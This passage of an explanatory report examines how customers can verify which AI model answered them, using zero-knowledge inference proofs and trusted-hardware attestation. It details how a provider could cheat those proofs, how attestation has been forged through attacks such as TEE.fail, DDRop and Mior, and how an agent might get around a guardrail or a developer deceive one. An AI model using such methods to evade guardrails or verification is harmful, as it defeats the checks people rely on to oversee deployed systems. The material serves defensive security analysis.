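Two of the groups cover computation, one for the prompt and one for the reply, and the third covers the choice of tokens. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, writing the reply is only about 5% of the computation. If the prompt and reply shared a group, a provider could have model B write the whole reply and stay far below a threshold of one half.

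The version that uses outside randomness needs fewer samples because the provider can't test commitments in private. Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and a false-acceptance chance of 2⁻²⁰, which gives 30 + 21 = 51 samples per group, or 153 in total. This works only if the customer or an auditor stores the provider's commitment before releasing the random seed. Otherwise the provider could change its record to suit the sample.

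### What a provider can still do

The security theorem gives no protection below the threshold. Song writes that a provider could skip just under half of the work in a group on every reply "and still be accepted". The sampling formula implies this would be much harder in practice, because the verifier rejects the proof if any sampled part is wrong. With 49% of the work wrong, all 105 samples miss the wrong parts about once in 2¹⁰² attempts, which is too rare for a provider to exploit. With 20% wrong, they miss about once in 15 billion attempts, and with 10% wrong, about once in 64,000. Each attempt takes only a few hashes, so a provider cheating on a tenth of the work could retry until it found a sample that passes. If the randomness came from outside, 51 samples would catch the same provider 99.5% of the time.

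Small changes to the text are even harder to detect. The provider can cut "but only with food" from the end of a 200-token reply by falsifying one choice, ending the reply where the model would have written "but". A sample of 105 choices has a 59% chance (0.995¹⁰⁵) of missing that one.

Other cheats exploit how the system measures bad work. In one test, Song skipped every other layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which saved 38% of the computation. The skipped layers' recorded inputs were all zeros. Any matrix times zero is zero, so the records were consistent and only 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. Song's remedy is to count a part as wrong if anything that fed into it, up to three steps back, was wrong. The paper puts the share of bad work under this rule at 38% in the text but 98.7% in a table, and only the higher figure exceeds the default threshold. Skipping so many layers ruins the output,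 so no provider would use this exact cheat.

A more elaborate version might be practical, in which the provider processes the prompt normally through the first few layers and then replaces its internal values with zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt in an 80-layer model, while only about 4% would count as wrong. Song considers the cheat too exotic to defend against, since the provider would have to design it around the proof system, and nobody has measured how much it would harm the replies.

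With long texts, a provider can also ignore earlier tokens that have little influence. Dropping only the least important ones changes the output by less than ordinary rounding would. For texts of 32,768 tokens, Song calculates that a provider with perfect knowledge of which tokens to drop could save 52 to 55% of the computation. Recording one more number for each token and attention unit would lower this to 33 to 37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens mattered, so it would save less.

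The provider can also influence the random draws. It contributes its own random number to each request, and Song doesn't try to stop it from discarding that number and drawing again until it likes the reply. This saves no computation, but a provider that wanted to steer the answer about the medicines might still do it.

### When an honest provider can't produce a proof

Suppose the provider honestly ran model A and rounding gave "after" the highest score, but the surrogate scores "with" higher. Under a strict rule, no valid proof of the reply exists. The customer sees only that the proof is missing and can't tell whether the provider swapped in model B.

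The missing proof also leaks information. Whether a failure occurs depends on the weights, the hidden system prompt and other internal values. The simulator in the definition of zero knowledge doesn't have these secrets, so it can't determine which requests should fail. Song shows that even one failure in 2²⁰ replies (about a million) breaks the definition, because an attacker who sends 2²⁰ requests would see at least one failure with probability 63%. Attackers could also look for prompts that make failures more likely. Because rounding depends on the other requests in the batch, a failure might also reveal something about another customer's request.

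The provider can't solve this by announcing an outage whenever a proof fails, because the outage would depend on the same secrets and reveal the same information. An outage is harmless only if the provider bases the decision on public facts, such as a maintenance schedule.

Song's tolerances are meant to prevent these failures altogether. If every kernel stays within its stated rounding limits, every honest reply passes, including replies to hostile prompts. But Song's tests showed that the default setting in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, breaks this condition by allowing BF16 subtotals in some long sums. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B were out of tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. Correcting the setting and computing the final token scores more precisely slowed the serving software by 1.2 to 2.7%. A kernel that breaks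 its limits makes honest proofs fail, so the leak returns, but it doesn't help a cheat to pass.

A provider that serves an integer surrogate avoids rounding mismatches, because the serving software and the prover calculate exactly the same numbers.

### From theorem to program

A theorem about a protocol protects a customer only if the program the customer runs follows that protocol. FlashProve's developers proved its completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal argument. Pogorelec reports that they also wrote two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct but doesn't rule out that an attacker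 could design a proof on which they differ.

The developers warn that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what the paper claims. The release includes an interactive tool to help with this.

No formal proof covers the prover program. This matters little for soundness, since the verifier should reject a bad proof whoever made it. But zero knowledge depends on the prover hiding the weights with fresh random numbers. If a bug made the prover reuse those numbers, its proofs could pass every check while leaking the model. According to Song, the formal proof of zero knowledge covers single requests but not yet the batches that give FlashProve its higher speeds.

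Song's Lean proofs cover the sampling arithmetic, including every entry in the table above, and the rule for choosing tokens. They don't show that the code builds the equations described in the theorem, so they wouldn't rule out a missing range check like the one behind Solberg's wrap-around forgery. They also assume that the polynomial commitment is secure and leave out the rounding bounds, which Song derived on paper and tested on real models.

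Lean can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, for which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem in August 2026. The blog post still calls Lean code an important signal, but advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written code.

A soundness bug can go unnoticed for a long time in a deployed system, as one did in the cryptocurrency Zcash. Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs to ensure that hidden payments don't create new coins. In March 2018, a cryptographer at the company behind it found that the public record of its parameter ceremony contained values that the setup should have left out. Anyone who understood the flaw could have used them to forge proofs and create coins. The mistake came from the research paper that the developers had followed, and experts had overlooked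 it for years. The company fixed the flaw in October 2018, announced it in February 2019, and said it had found no evidence of counterfeiting.

A forged proof of inference would be just as hard to notice, because it would pass the same checks as a real one. Customers who had kept their proofs could recheck them with a corrected verifier, which would expose any forgery that relied on a skipped check. If the bug was a missing equation, the old proofs could not show whether they were forged, and the provider would have to make new ones.

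## What does trusted-hardware attestation prove?

A provider can run the original model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which avoids both the heavy computation of zero-knowledge proofs and the mismatch between the original model and its integer version. A TEE is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read its memory or change its software. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software it loaded. This approach requires customers to trust the company that made the chip.

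### How a chip attests to its software

Intel's SGX isolates a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives. Amazon's cloud has its own system, Nitro Enclaves.

Suppose the provider of model A uses TDX. Before the virtual machine starts, trusted Intel software hashes its starting image. As the machine boots, it hashes further components, such as the operating system and the program that will run the model, and adds these hashes to a few special registers. Software can't overwrite these registers. It can only extend them:

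new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

If the provider changes any component, the final value changes, and software that loads later cannot practically restore the expected value. Together, these 48-byte values form the measurement.

The customer now sends a nonce. The software in the TEE asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement and 64 bytes of the software's own choosing, which can include a hash of the nonce. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how an outsider can come to trust this report. The processor adds an authentication code, which it computes with a secret key. As with the codes in Basu's tool receipts, checking the code requires the same secret key, so the customer can't do it. A small Intel program in a TEE of its own, the quoting enclave, therefore checks the code and signs the report with a private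 key. Intel's certificates vouch for the matching public key. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the result in simplified form as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

Intel calls the signed report a quote.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, which need their own attestation. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on session keys and encrypt the traffic between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's report in the evidence for every operation that uses a GPU. If the provider connected an ordinary GPU, the report would be missing and the verifier would reject the evidence.

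The customer's software checks both certificate chains and the nonce, then compares the measurements with known-good values. It must also check that debug mode was off, since that mode lets an operator look inside the TEE, and that the firmware isn't an old version with known flaws. If everything passes, the customer has learned that

a genuine chip from this manufacturer loaded software with this hash

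### Connecting the machine to the reply

A provider could keep one attested machine running model A while model B answers customers on an ordinary server. When a customer sends a nonce, the provider forwards it to the attested machine, then returns that machine's fresh, valid quote with B's paragraph about the two medicines. The quote describes a real machine running A, but it doesn't show that this machine produced the paragraph.

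The software in the TEE can tie an attestation to a particular exchange by putting a hash of the question and the reply into the 64 bytes it controls, which the hardware then signs. However, the provider needs a new hardware attestation for every reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 98 milliseconds for each one on Nitro Enclaves. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured between 0.7 and 1 second with TDX and an H100.

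A signing key reduces this overhead. When the program starts, it creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key into the quote. The private key stays in protected memory, and the program uses it to sign a receipt for each reply. The customer checks the quote once, then uses the public key to check each later receipt. If model B writes the paragraph on another machine, the provider can't sign it with that key. In one of Duddu and He's applications, hardware attestations added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time, while signatures from a key inside the TEE added 0.003 to 0.005%.

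Duddu and He also cover many replies with one hardware attestation, using the same kind of hash tree as a transparency log. For four customers, the program hashes each one's request and reply into a leaf and computes

root = Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D))

The hardware signs only the root. Customer C receives customer D's leaf, L_D, and Hash(L_A, L_B), recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. In a batch of a thousand replies, each customer needs about ten hashes. Each leaf should be a hiding commitment, so that customer C can't test guesses about D's question against L_D. The first customer in a batch has to wait for the batch to close before receiving the evidence.

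### The Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for receipts that a program signs inside a TEE. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and its July 2026 version supports TDX and Nitro Enclaves. A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, uses Ed25519 signatures and is typically under a kilobyte.

On TDX, the program hashes its public key, the session nonce and a few other values with SHA-512. The 64-byte result exactly fills the space in the quote. Tsyrulnikov forbids using the signing key for anything except receipts. Otherwise an attacker might get the program to sign some other kind of message and pass it off as a receipt.

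The draft classifies each field by what could confirm it. For a customer, the main fields compare as follows:

| Field | What the customer can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Their own copies |
| Nonce | The nonce they sent |
| Hash of the weights | A trusted, published hash of model A |
| Measurements and hash of the attestation document | The attestation document, once they have verified it |
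| Model name, version, time, running time, memory use | Nothing |

A customer who checks only the receipt's signature learns no more than they would from any other signed receipt. They must also get the attestation document, verify it, and confirm that it contains the signing key. Tsyrulnikov leaves the procedure for verifying that document to the hardware platforms.

The draft also says it does not aim to prove that the model is correct, prove that the provider deleted the customer's data, or link several calls into one record. The receipt covers only the CPU. A provider may issue one on a machine with an H100 but must not present it as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. An operator with access to an unprotected GPU could swap the model by replacing the weights after the program had hashed them, so the customer also needs Nvidia's report.

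A program usually requests its attestation quote when it starts, perhaps weeks before it produces a particular reply. The receipt shows that a key from an attested program signed the reply, but the timestamp comes from the program's own clock. A nonce gives better evidence of freshness to the customer who chose it, but not to an auditor who sees the receipt a year later, so Tsyrulnikov recommends an outside record such as a transparency log.

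### Running model B with and without measured weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design in which the program inside the TEE is a generic loader. The loader receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The software image isn't secret, so it can't contain the weights. The same image can serve many models, so the measurement is the same whichever model the loader runs.

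Suppose the provider starts an approved loader of this kind, gives it model B's weights, and writes "A" in a settings file that the chip doesn't measure. The quote is valid because the loader is the approved one. The loader copies the name from the settings file into a receipt and signs it with its attested key. The customer accepts the receipt even though B generated the paragraph.

To prevent this, the loader can hash the weights itself and put that hash into the receipt. Model B's hash won't match the one published for model A, so the customer rejects the reply. The provider could rewrite the loader to report A's hash whatever it loads, but the new loader would have a different measurement. The customer therefore has to check both the hash, which identifies the weights, and the measurement, which identifies the program that computed the hash.

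The loader must also hash the copy of the weights it will use. If it hashed a file on disk and read the file again later, the operator could replace the file in between. Duddu and He hash the weights in protected memory, once at start-up. Hashing took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A provider running the right weights can still cheat by changing settings. Tsyrulnikov points out that the hash identifies the stored model, not the numbers used in the calculation, which may be quantized. If the attestation doesn't measure the settings for number format and input length, the provider can advertise 16-bit numbers but calculate with 4-bit ones, or cut off long inputs without the customer knowing. Duddu and He's attestation for each reply therefore covers the system prompt and input as well as the weights and output. A customer who isn't allowed to see the system prompt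 can compare its hash with one the owner has published.

PAL\*M extends this approach to other operations on a model. For a single reply, the evidence contains

h(question), h(model), h(tokenizer), h(reply), GPU report

where h is a hash function and the tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. For a chat, the program adds a hash of all the earlier questions and replies, which would expose a provider that dropped the start of a long conversation to save money. PAL\*M can also attest that a program quantized a particular model, with hashes of the weights before and after. A provider that openly serves a smaller copy of model A could combine this evidence with the evidence for each reply, and so show where the copy came from.

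In the prototype, producing evidence for a single prompt to Llama 3.1 8B raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, almost entirely because the program had to hash the weights. Over a session of 50 prompts, the time rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. The paper gives 11% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, and found that it met their security goals. They modelled the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so they didn't test whether an attacker could switch GPUs.

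Even with attestation, a provider that can read replies as they leave the TEE can submit the customer's question ten times and forward the reply it likes best, with a valid receipt. The program in the TEE could prevent this by rejecting any nonce it has already seen, though it would need to remember used nonces after a restart. It could also encrypt each reply so that only the customer can read it, which would prevent the provider from choosing a reply by its content.

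### What the hash stands for

A measurement is a 48-byte hash, and a customer can't tell from it whether the software is trustworthy. Someone has to connect the hash to a program that people have examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone who relies on the program inspect its source code, but the provider could still compile a different program than the one it published. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, so outsiders can build the program themselves and compare its hash with the measurement.

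Every build step has to be reproducible, including packaging the program with its libraries. If that isn't possible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or customers can rely on a build that a third party has checked. Each software update changes the measurement, so someone has to repeat this work after each one.

The reference value also has to cover the right software. On a TDX machine, the registers that Tsyrulnikov's format requires mainly describe the platform, and the ones that identify the application are optional. A provider could leave out the optional values and still produce a well-formed receipt, so Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to reject any receipt missing a register they need to identify the program.

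Approved software can still contain bugs. If the published serving program sometimes drops the last few words of a reply, a TEE will still run it and sign the shortened reply, even if the missing words are "but only with food". The image may also include a programming language, many libraries and, with TDX, a whole operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing everything the program doesn't need, since a flaw in any of these components could expose the weights or let an attacker take control.

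Jin and colleagues' system shows how much can remain outside the measurement. They wanted developers of AI agents to be able to prove that they use a particular guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs and actions against safety rules. The measured program contains an open-source guardrail. It then loads the developer's agent as a secret, unmeasured input, so the developer can keep the system prompt private. For each reply, the attestation includes a hash of the user's message x and the response r:

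d = Hash(x, r)

When the researchers changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply, verification failed every time. But an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might get around the guardrail if the attestation doesn't measure the agent's code. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not code. They also warn that a developer can study the public guardrail and learn to deceive it, so the evidence does not prove safety.

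The models ran outside the TEE too. The agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, and one of the guardrails sent text to the safety model Llama Guard 3 through the routing service OpenRouter. The measured program can check that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter server, but it can't verify which model answered. A host could replace Llama Guard 3 with a cheaper model, and the attestation would still be valid.

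This kind of evidence could nevertheless help customers of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested. A reseller could run an open-source forwarding program in a TEE and prove that it sent each question to the official service and returned the answer unchanged. The customer would still have to trust the official service, but not the reseller.

### How much speed a TEE costs

Even with recent systems such as Sable and FlashProve, generating a zero-knowledge proof takes roughly 40 to 95 times as long as ordinary inference, and with the older zkGPT it took more than 1,500 times as long. TEEs usually add only a few percent to inference time. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 on Intel processors and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% in most configurations and increased the delay per token by up to 20%.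 Most of the overhead comes from encrypting memory and running inside a virtual machine. On servers with two processors, the overhead of Intel's TDX rose to 12–24%, because the processors also encrypt the data they exchange and the software distributed data poorly between them.

On an H100, the same researchers measured a loss of 4 to 8%, which shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, data passing between GPUs therefore has to go through the CPU, which is much slower. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

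Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect on a server with eight B200s. The authors work at a company called Confidential.ai. They ran each test with and without protection on the same machine, and found that almost none of the cost comes from the arithmetic. It comes mainly from communication. Each time the CPU tells the GPU to start an operation, the encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of writing, which adds

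185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third. The software can avoid most of this by recording a whole series of operations and starting them with one command. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Unmodified serving software can lose even more because, with protection on, the GPU has to wait each time the software copies finished tokens to the CPU. Normally, the GPU works on the next step during the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all of this loss.

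| Hardware | Measured by | Overhead | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, SGX | Chrapek and colleagues | 5 to 6% | Llama 2 |
| CPU, TDX | Chrapek and colleagues | 6 to 11% | Llama 2 |
| One H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | 4 to 8% | Llama 2 7B |
| One B200, unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 34 to 39% | Qwen3-8B |
| One B200, patched software | Asad and Grunseid | About 1%, 6.5% at worst | Qwen2.5-72B |
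| Four B200s | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5% | MiniMax-M2.7 |
| Eight B200s | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% | MiniMax-M2.7 |

MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. The figures for this model apply to replies of about 2,000 tokens. With replies of 256 tokens, the overhead on eight GPUs rose to about 14%, because reading the prompt requires much more traffic between GPUs than writing the reply does. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes.

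Overhead can be higher for small services. Jin and colleagues' agent took 25 to 38% longer to generate replies and run its guardrails on Nitro Enclaves. The TEE also needed a larger rented machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

### Designs from Apple, Google and Anthropic

The best-known consumer systems use attestation mainly to keep requests private, though the same mechanism can show what software answered them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* handles AI requests that a user's device can't process. Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even its own staff, can see the data, and that the servers keep none of it after replying. According to a passage from Apple quoted in a forum post on ComputerBase, a German technology site, the company records each software release in a public transparency log. Before the user's device sends a request, it encrypts the request's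 key so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read that key.

This order also solves the problem of the unattested second server. If only an attested machine can read the question about the medicines, nobody can secretly pass it to model B elsewhere unless the attested software forwards it, and researchers can inspect that software to check whether it does.

Google's *Private AI Compute* likewise uses attestation and encryption to connect a user's device to protected servers, which run Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the trusted servers rely on an AMD-based TEE to isolate memory from the host. A Google technical brief describes a "hardened TPU platform" with protections comparable to a typical TEE's. The servers check each other's attestations before they exchange data.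 TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reports that an external auditor has reviewed the initial design.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design protects the weights as well as customers' data, so that a developer can run its model on someone else's hardware. The weights stay encrypted until the loader has started. The loader then creates a temporary key pair and sends a key-management service an attestation that contains the public key. If the measurement in the attestation is on the approved list, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key, so only the loader can recover it. The developer therefore knows which program receives its weights. A customer still needs the receipt to include a hash of the weights, because the host could give the same loader another model.

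If the key service runs in the developer's cloud account, an attacker who takes over that account can change the approved list and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The design therefore lets the key service run inside a TEE too, although this is harder to build.

Customers also have to consider who controls the attestation keys. In Apple's original system, Apple makes the chips, writes the software and operates the servers. The security firm Trail of Bits concluded in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees there, since Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple has since extended the service to machines in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent public-style ledger of the hardware in use and a requirement that any component that could leak user data have attestations from at least two independent vendors. Stealing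 one vendor's signing key should then not be enough to fake a trusted server.

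## When can attestation be forged?

With attestation, the customer trusts a chip instead of the provider, but the provider often owns the chip. Apple and Google run their own AI servers, and a small host may keep its machines in a building it controls. In these cases, the party with the most to gain from a false attestation can open the machine that holds the chip.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from the guarantees of their server TEEs. They design these TEEs for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep intruders away from the machines. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that many applications use TEEs precisely so that nobody has to trust the operator.

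### Attackers who can touch the machine

The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, records encrypted memory traffic using an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

The researchers exploited a design trade-off in server chips. To protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, Intel switched to a simpler form of encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the traffic but can recognise repeated values, and the researchers used the repetitions to work out secret keys. On fully updated Intel machines, they obtained the key used to authenticate a chip's quotes. Intel's checks rated these machines "UpToDate", the highest level.

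Anyone with such a key can sign a quote containing any measurement, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It also reports that a forged quote full of nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest level.

A cheating provider could forge a quote containing the measurement of model A's approved program and the provider's own public key. It could then run model B on an ordinary server and sign receipts that contain the hash of A's weights. The certificates, nonce, measurement and weights hash would all pass the customer's checks.

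The GPU's separate attestation doesn't prevent this. The customer relies on software in the virtual machine to identify the GPU it uses, so malicious software can present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, and passed Nvidia's attestation while a language-model application ran without any TEE protection.

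On AMD's Zen 5 chips, the researchers extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. A provider that copied the key the attested program uses to sign its replies could forge receipts while the quote stayed genuine. The test used a different signature scheme from the Ed25519 scheme in Tsyrulnikov's receipts, so nobody has yet shown this exact theft.

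Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device that interferes with that traffic. The parts cost $159, and installing the device takes a single visit of a few minutes. An attacker who controls the host's software can then do the rest remotely.

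The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Server TEEs check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this gap to replace the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. The chip then signed a valid report for the wrong software. The forgery also works in TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks.

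DDRop doesn't steal a key, so the forger needs the altered machine for each new quote. This requirement does little to stop a provider that owns the machine. The device can also disturb protected virtual machines on AMD chips, but the team demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel's. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read data.

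### Attackers who control only the host's software

TEEs are meant to withstand an operator who controls all the ordinary software on the machine. AMD therefore usually fixes attacks that require only that control, but it chose not to fix one on its older Milan processors.

AMD designed its attestation to expose outdated firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the key that signs its reports depends on the firmware version. In simplified form,

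seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 receives a seed produced by 245 successive hashes, and version 11 receives one produced by 244. Version 11 can hash its seed once more to get version 10's, but version 10 can't reverse a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who takes over old, faulty firmware should therefore be able to sign only as old firmware, and customers can protect themselves by requiring a recent version.

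*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) broke this protection on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin took over an old firmware version, then exploited a missing safeguard in the chip to recover the root seed. An attacker with this seed can compute the key for every firmware version and claim to run firmware that the machine doesn't have. The attacker must control the host and be able to install older firmware, which server operators can do without opening the case.

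AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply that the second step seemed to need no action because it depends on the first. That makes sense for owners who keep their own machines up to date, but it doesn't help a customer whose provider installs the old firmware on purpose, because the forged report can name the newest version. A customer who doesn't trust the machine's operator should probably reject attestations from Milan chips.

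*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on much newer AMD hardware. When SEV-SNP starts, a security processor on the chip fills in a table that records who owns each part of memory. The team made the chip complete this startup with part of the table missing. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the chip signed reports that described the harmless software.

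The team calls Mior a software-only attack. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) adds that it needs control of the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. A provider with its own AI servers could meet all these conditions. The team tested only one Zen 5 processor but thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected.

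Researchers had already attacked the start-up of the same table twice in little more than a year. *RMPocalypse* (2025) faked attestation, and so did Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware says has a 100% success rate. Mior exploits a separate flaw that AMD's fix for Fabricked didn't remove. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that the more than 200 vulnerabilities Intel and AMD disclosed in November 2026 included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

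### Attacks that only read

Other attacks leak secrets without forging anything. *SKYFALL*, made public in November 2026, lets a malicious hypervisor read data that a protected virtual machine has left in an AMD processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They changed the machine's software to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could succeed without this change.

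The immediate danger from such a leak is to privacy, since the operator might read a customer's question about two medicines. The same memory holds the key that signs receipts, though Skyfall did not test whether an attacker could read it.

### Genuine attestations from the wrong machine

A relay attack uses a legitimate server's genuine attestation, so the attacker doesn't have to forge any. Customers often check attestation while opening a connection, to confirm that the approved software is at the other end. They do this with attested TLS, a version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, a client could check a legitimate server's evidence and still encrypt its data to a malicious machine.

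The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the weakness affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It has the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a high severity rating.

A signed receipt for the reply would still reveal a swap to model B, as long as the customer takes the signing key from the genuine quote. But by then the malicious machine would already have read the question.

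| Attack | Access needed | Shown on | What the attacker gains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and host software | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD Zen 5 | Any Intel quote, made on any computer; on AMD, keys from a virtual machine | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
| DDRop | One brief visit and host software | Intel TDX, for forgery | A false measurement in a genuine quote | Both companies told in advance; both had ruled earlier memory attacks out of scope |
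| Milan root seed | Host software and firmware | AMD EPYC 7413 | Reports in that chip's name for any firmware version | First step mitigated in 2021, no action on the second |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | AMD EPYC 9135 | A false measurement in a genuine report | Firmware dated August 2026, platform update planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Leaked data, no forged report | Microcode dated August 2026, platform update planned for November |
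| CVE-2026-33697 | Ability to redirect the connection | Attested TLS | Another machine's genuine attestation | A standards group is adding formal verification |

### A leaked key and a broken proof system

Taking apart its own hardware doesn't help a provider forge a cryptographic proof, because the prover's machine contains no secret that would make a false statement pass. The nearest equivalent to an attestation key is the secret number behind KZG commitments, which participants in the setup ceremony are supposed to destroy.

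A leaked attestation key lets its holder forge quotes from that chip only. But if a customer accepts quotes from any genuine Intel chip, a cheating provider needs just one leaked key, and can use it until someone discovers the leak and Intel revokes the certificate. Discovery may take a long time because a forged quote looks the same as a real one. For the same reason, after revocation the customer can't be sure that the chip's earlier quotes were real. A transparency log that shows when each quote appeared helps only if the customer also knows when the key leaked.

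Anyone who knows a flaw in a proof system can forge proofs about any model that uses the system, whichever provider runs it. There is no single key to revoke, so customers need a corrected verifier. However, the damage is easier to repair than with a forged attestation, because a provider that has kept the weights, input and randomness can make new proofs of old replies. An attestation can't be redone this way because it concerns an event on a particular machine, which nobody can repeat.

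### Updates and revocation

An update restores the guarantee against a known software flaw, but customers need a way to check that the provider has installed it, so AMD's reports include the firmware version. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum value a report should contain: 29 for the EPYC 7003 series (Milan) and 5 for the newer 9005 series. A verifier that rejects lower values doesn't have to trust the provider's claim that it installed the update. On Milan, this check doesn't stop someone with the root seed, who can sign a report containing any value.

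An attack can become public before the update that addresses it is released. The platform update for Mior was due about a month after publication. For Fabricked, AMD released its platform updates in late 2025, months before the researchers disclosed the attack.

Firmware updates can't remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel has indicated that they can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD does sometimes release fixes for attacks outside its threat model. It did so, as an extra layer of defence, for the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which requires physical access.

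Revocation stops verifiers from accepting a key that is known to have leaked. It can't identify the leak or stop an operator from extracting another key from a second machine.

### Who holds the machine

Customers can guard against physical attacks by requiring that the machine be held by someone other than the provider. If the provider rents protected virtual machines from a large cloud company, it has no access to the memory slots, the BIOS or the hypervisor. It therefore can't carry out TEE.fail, DDRop, the Milan attack or Mior on them without the cloud company's help. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres.

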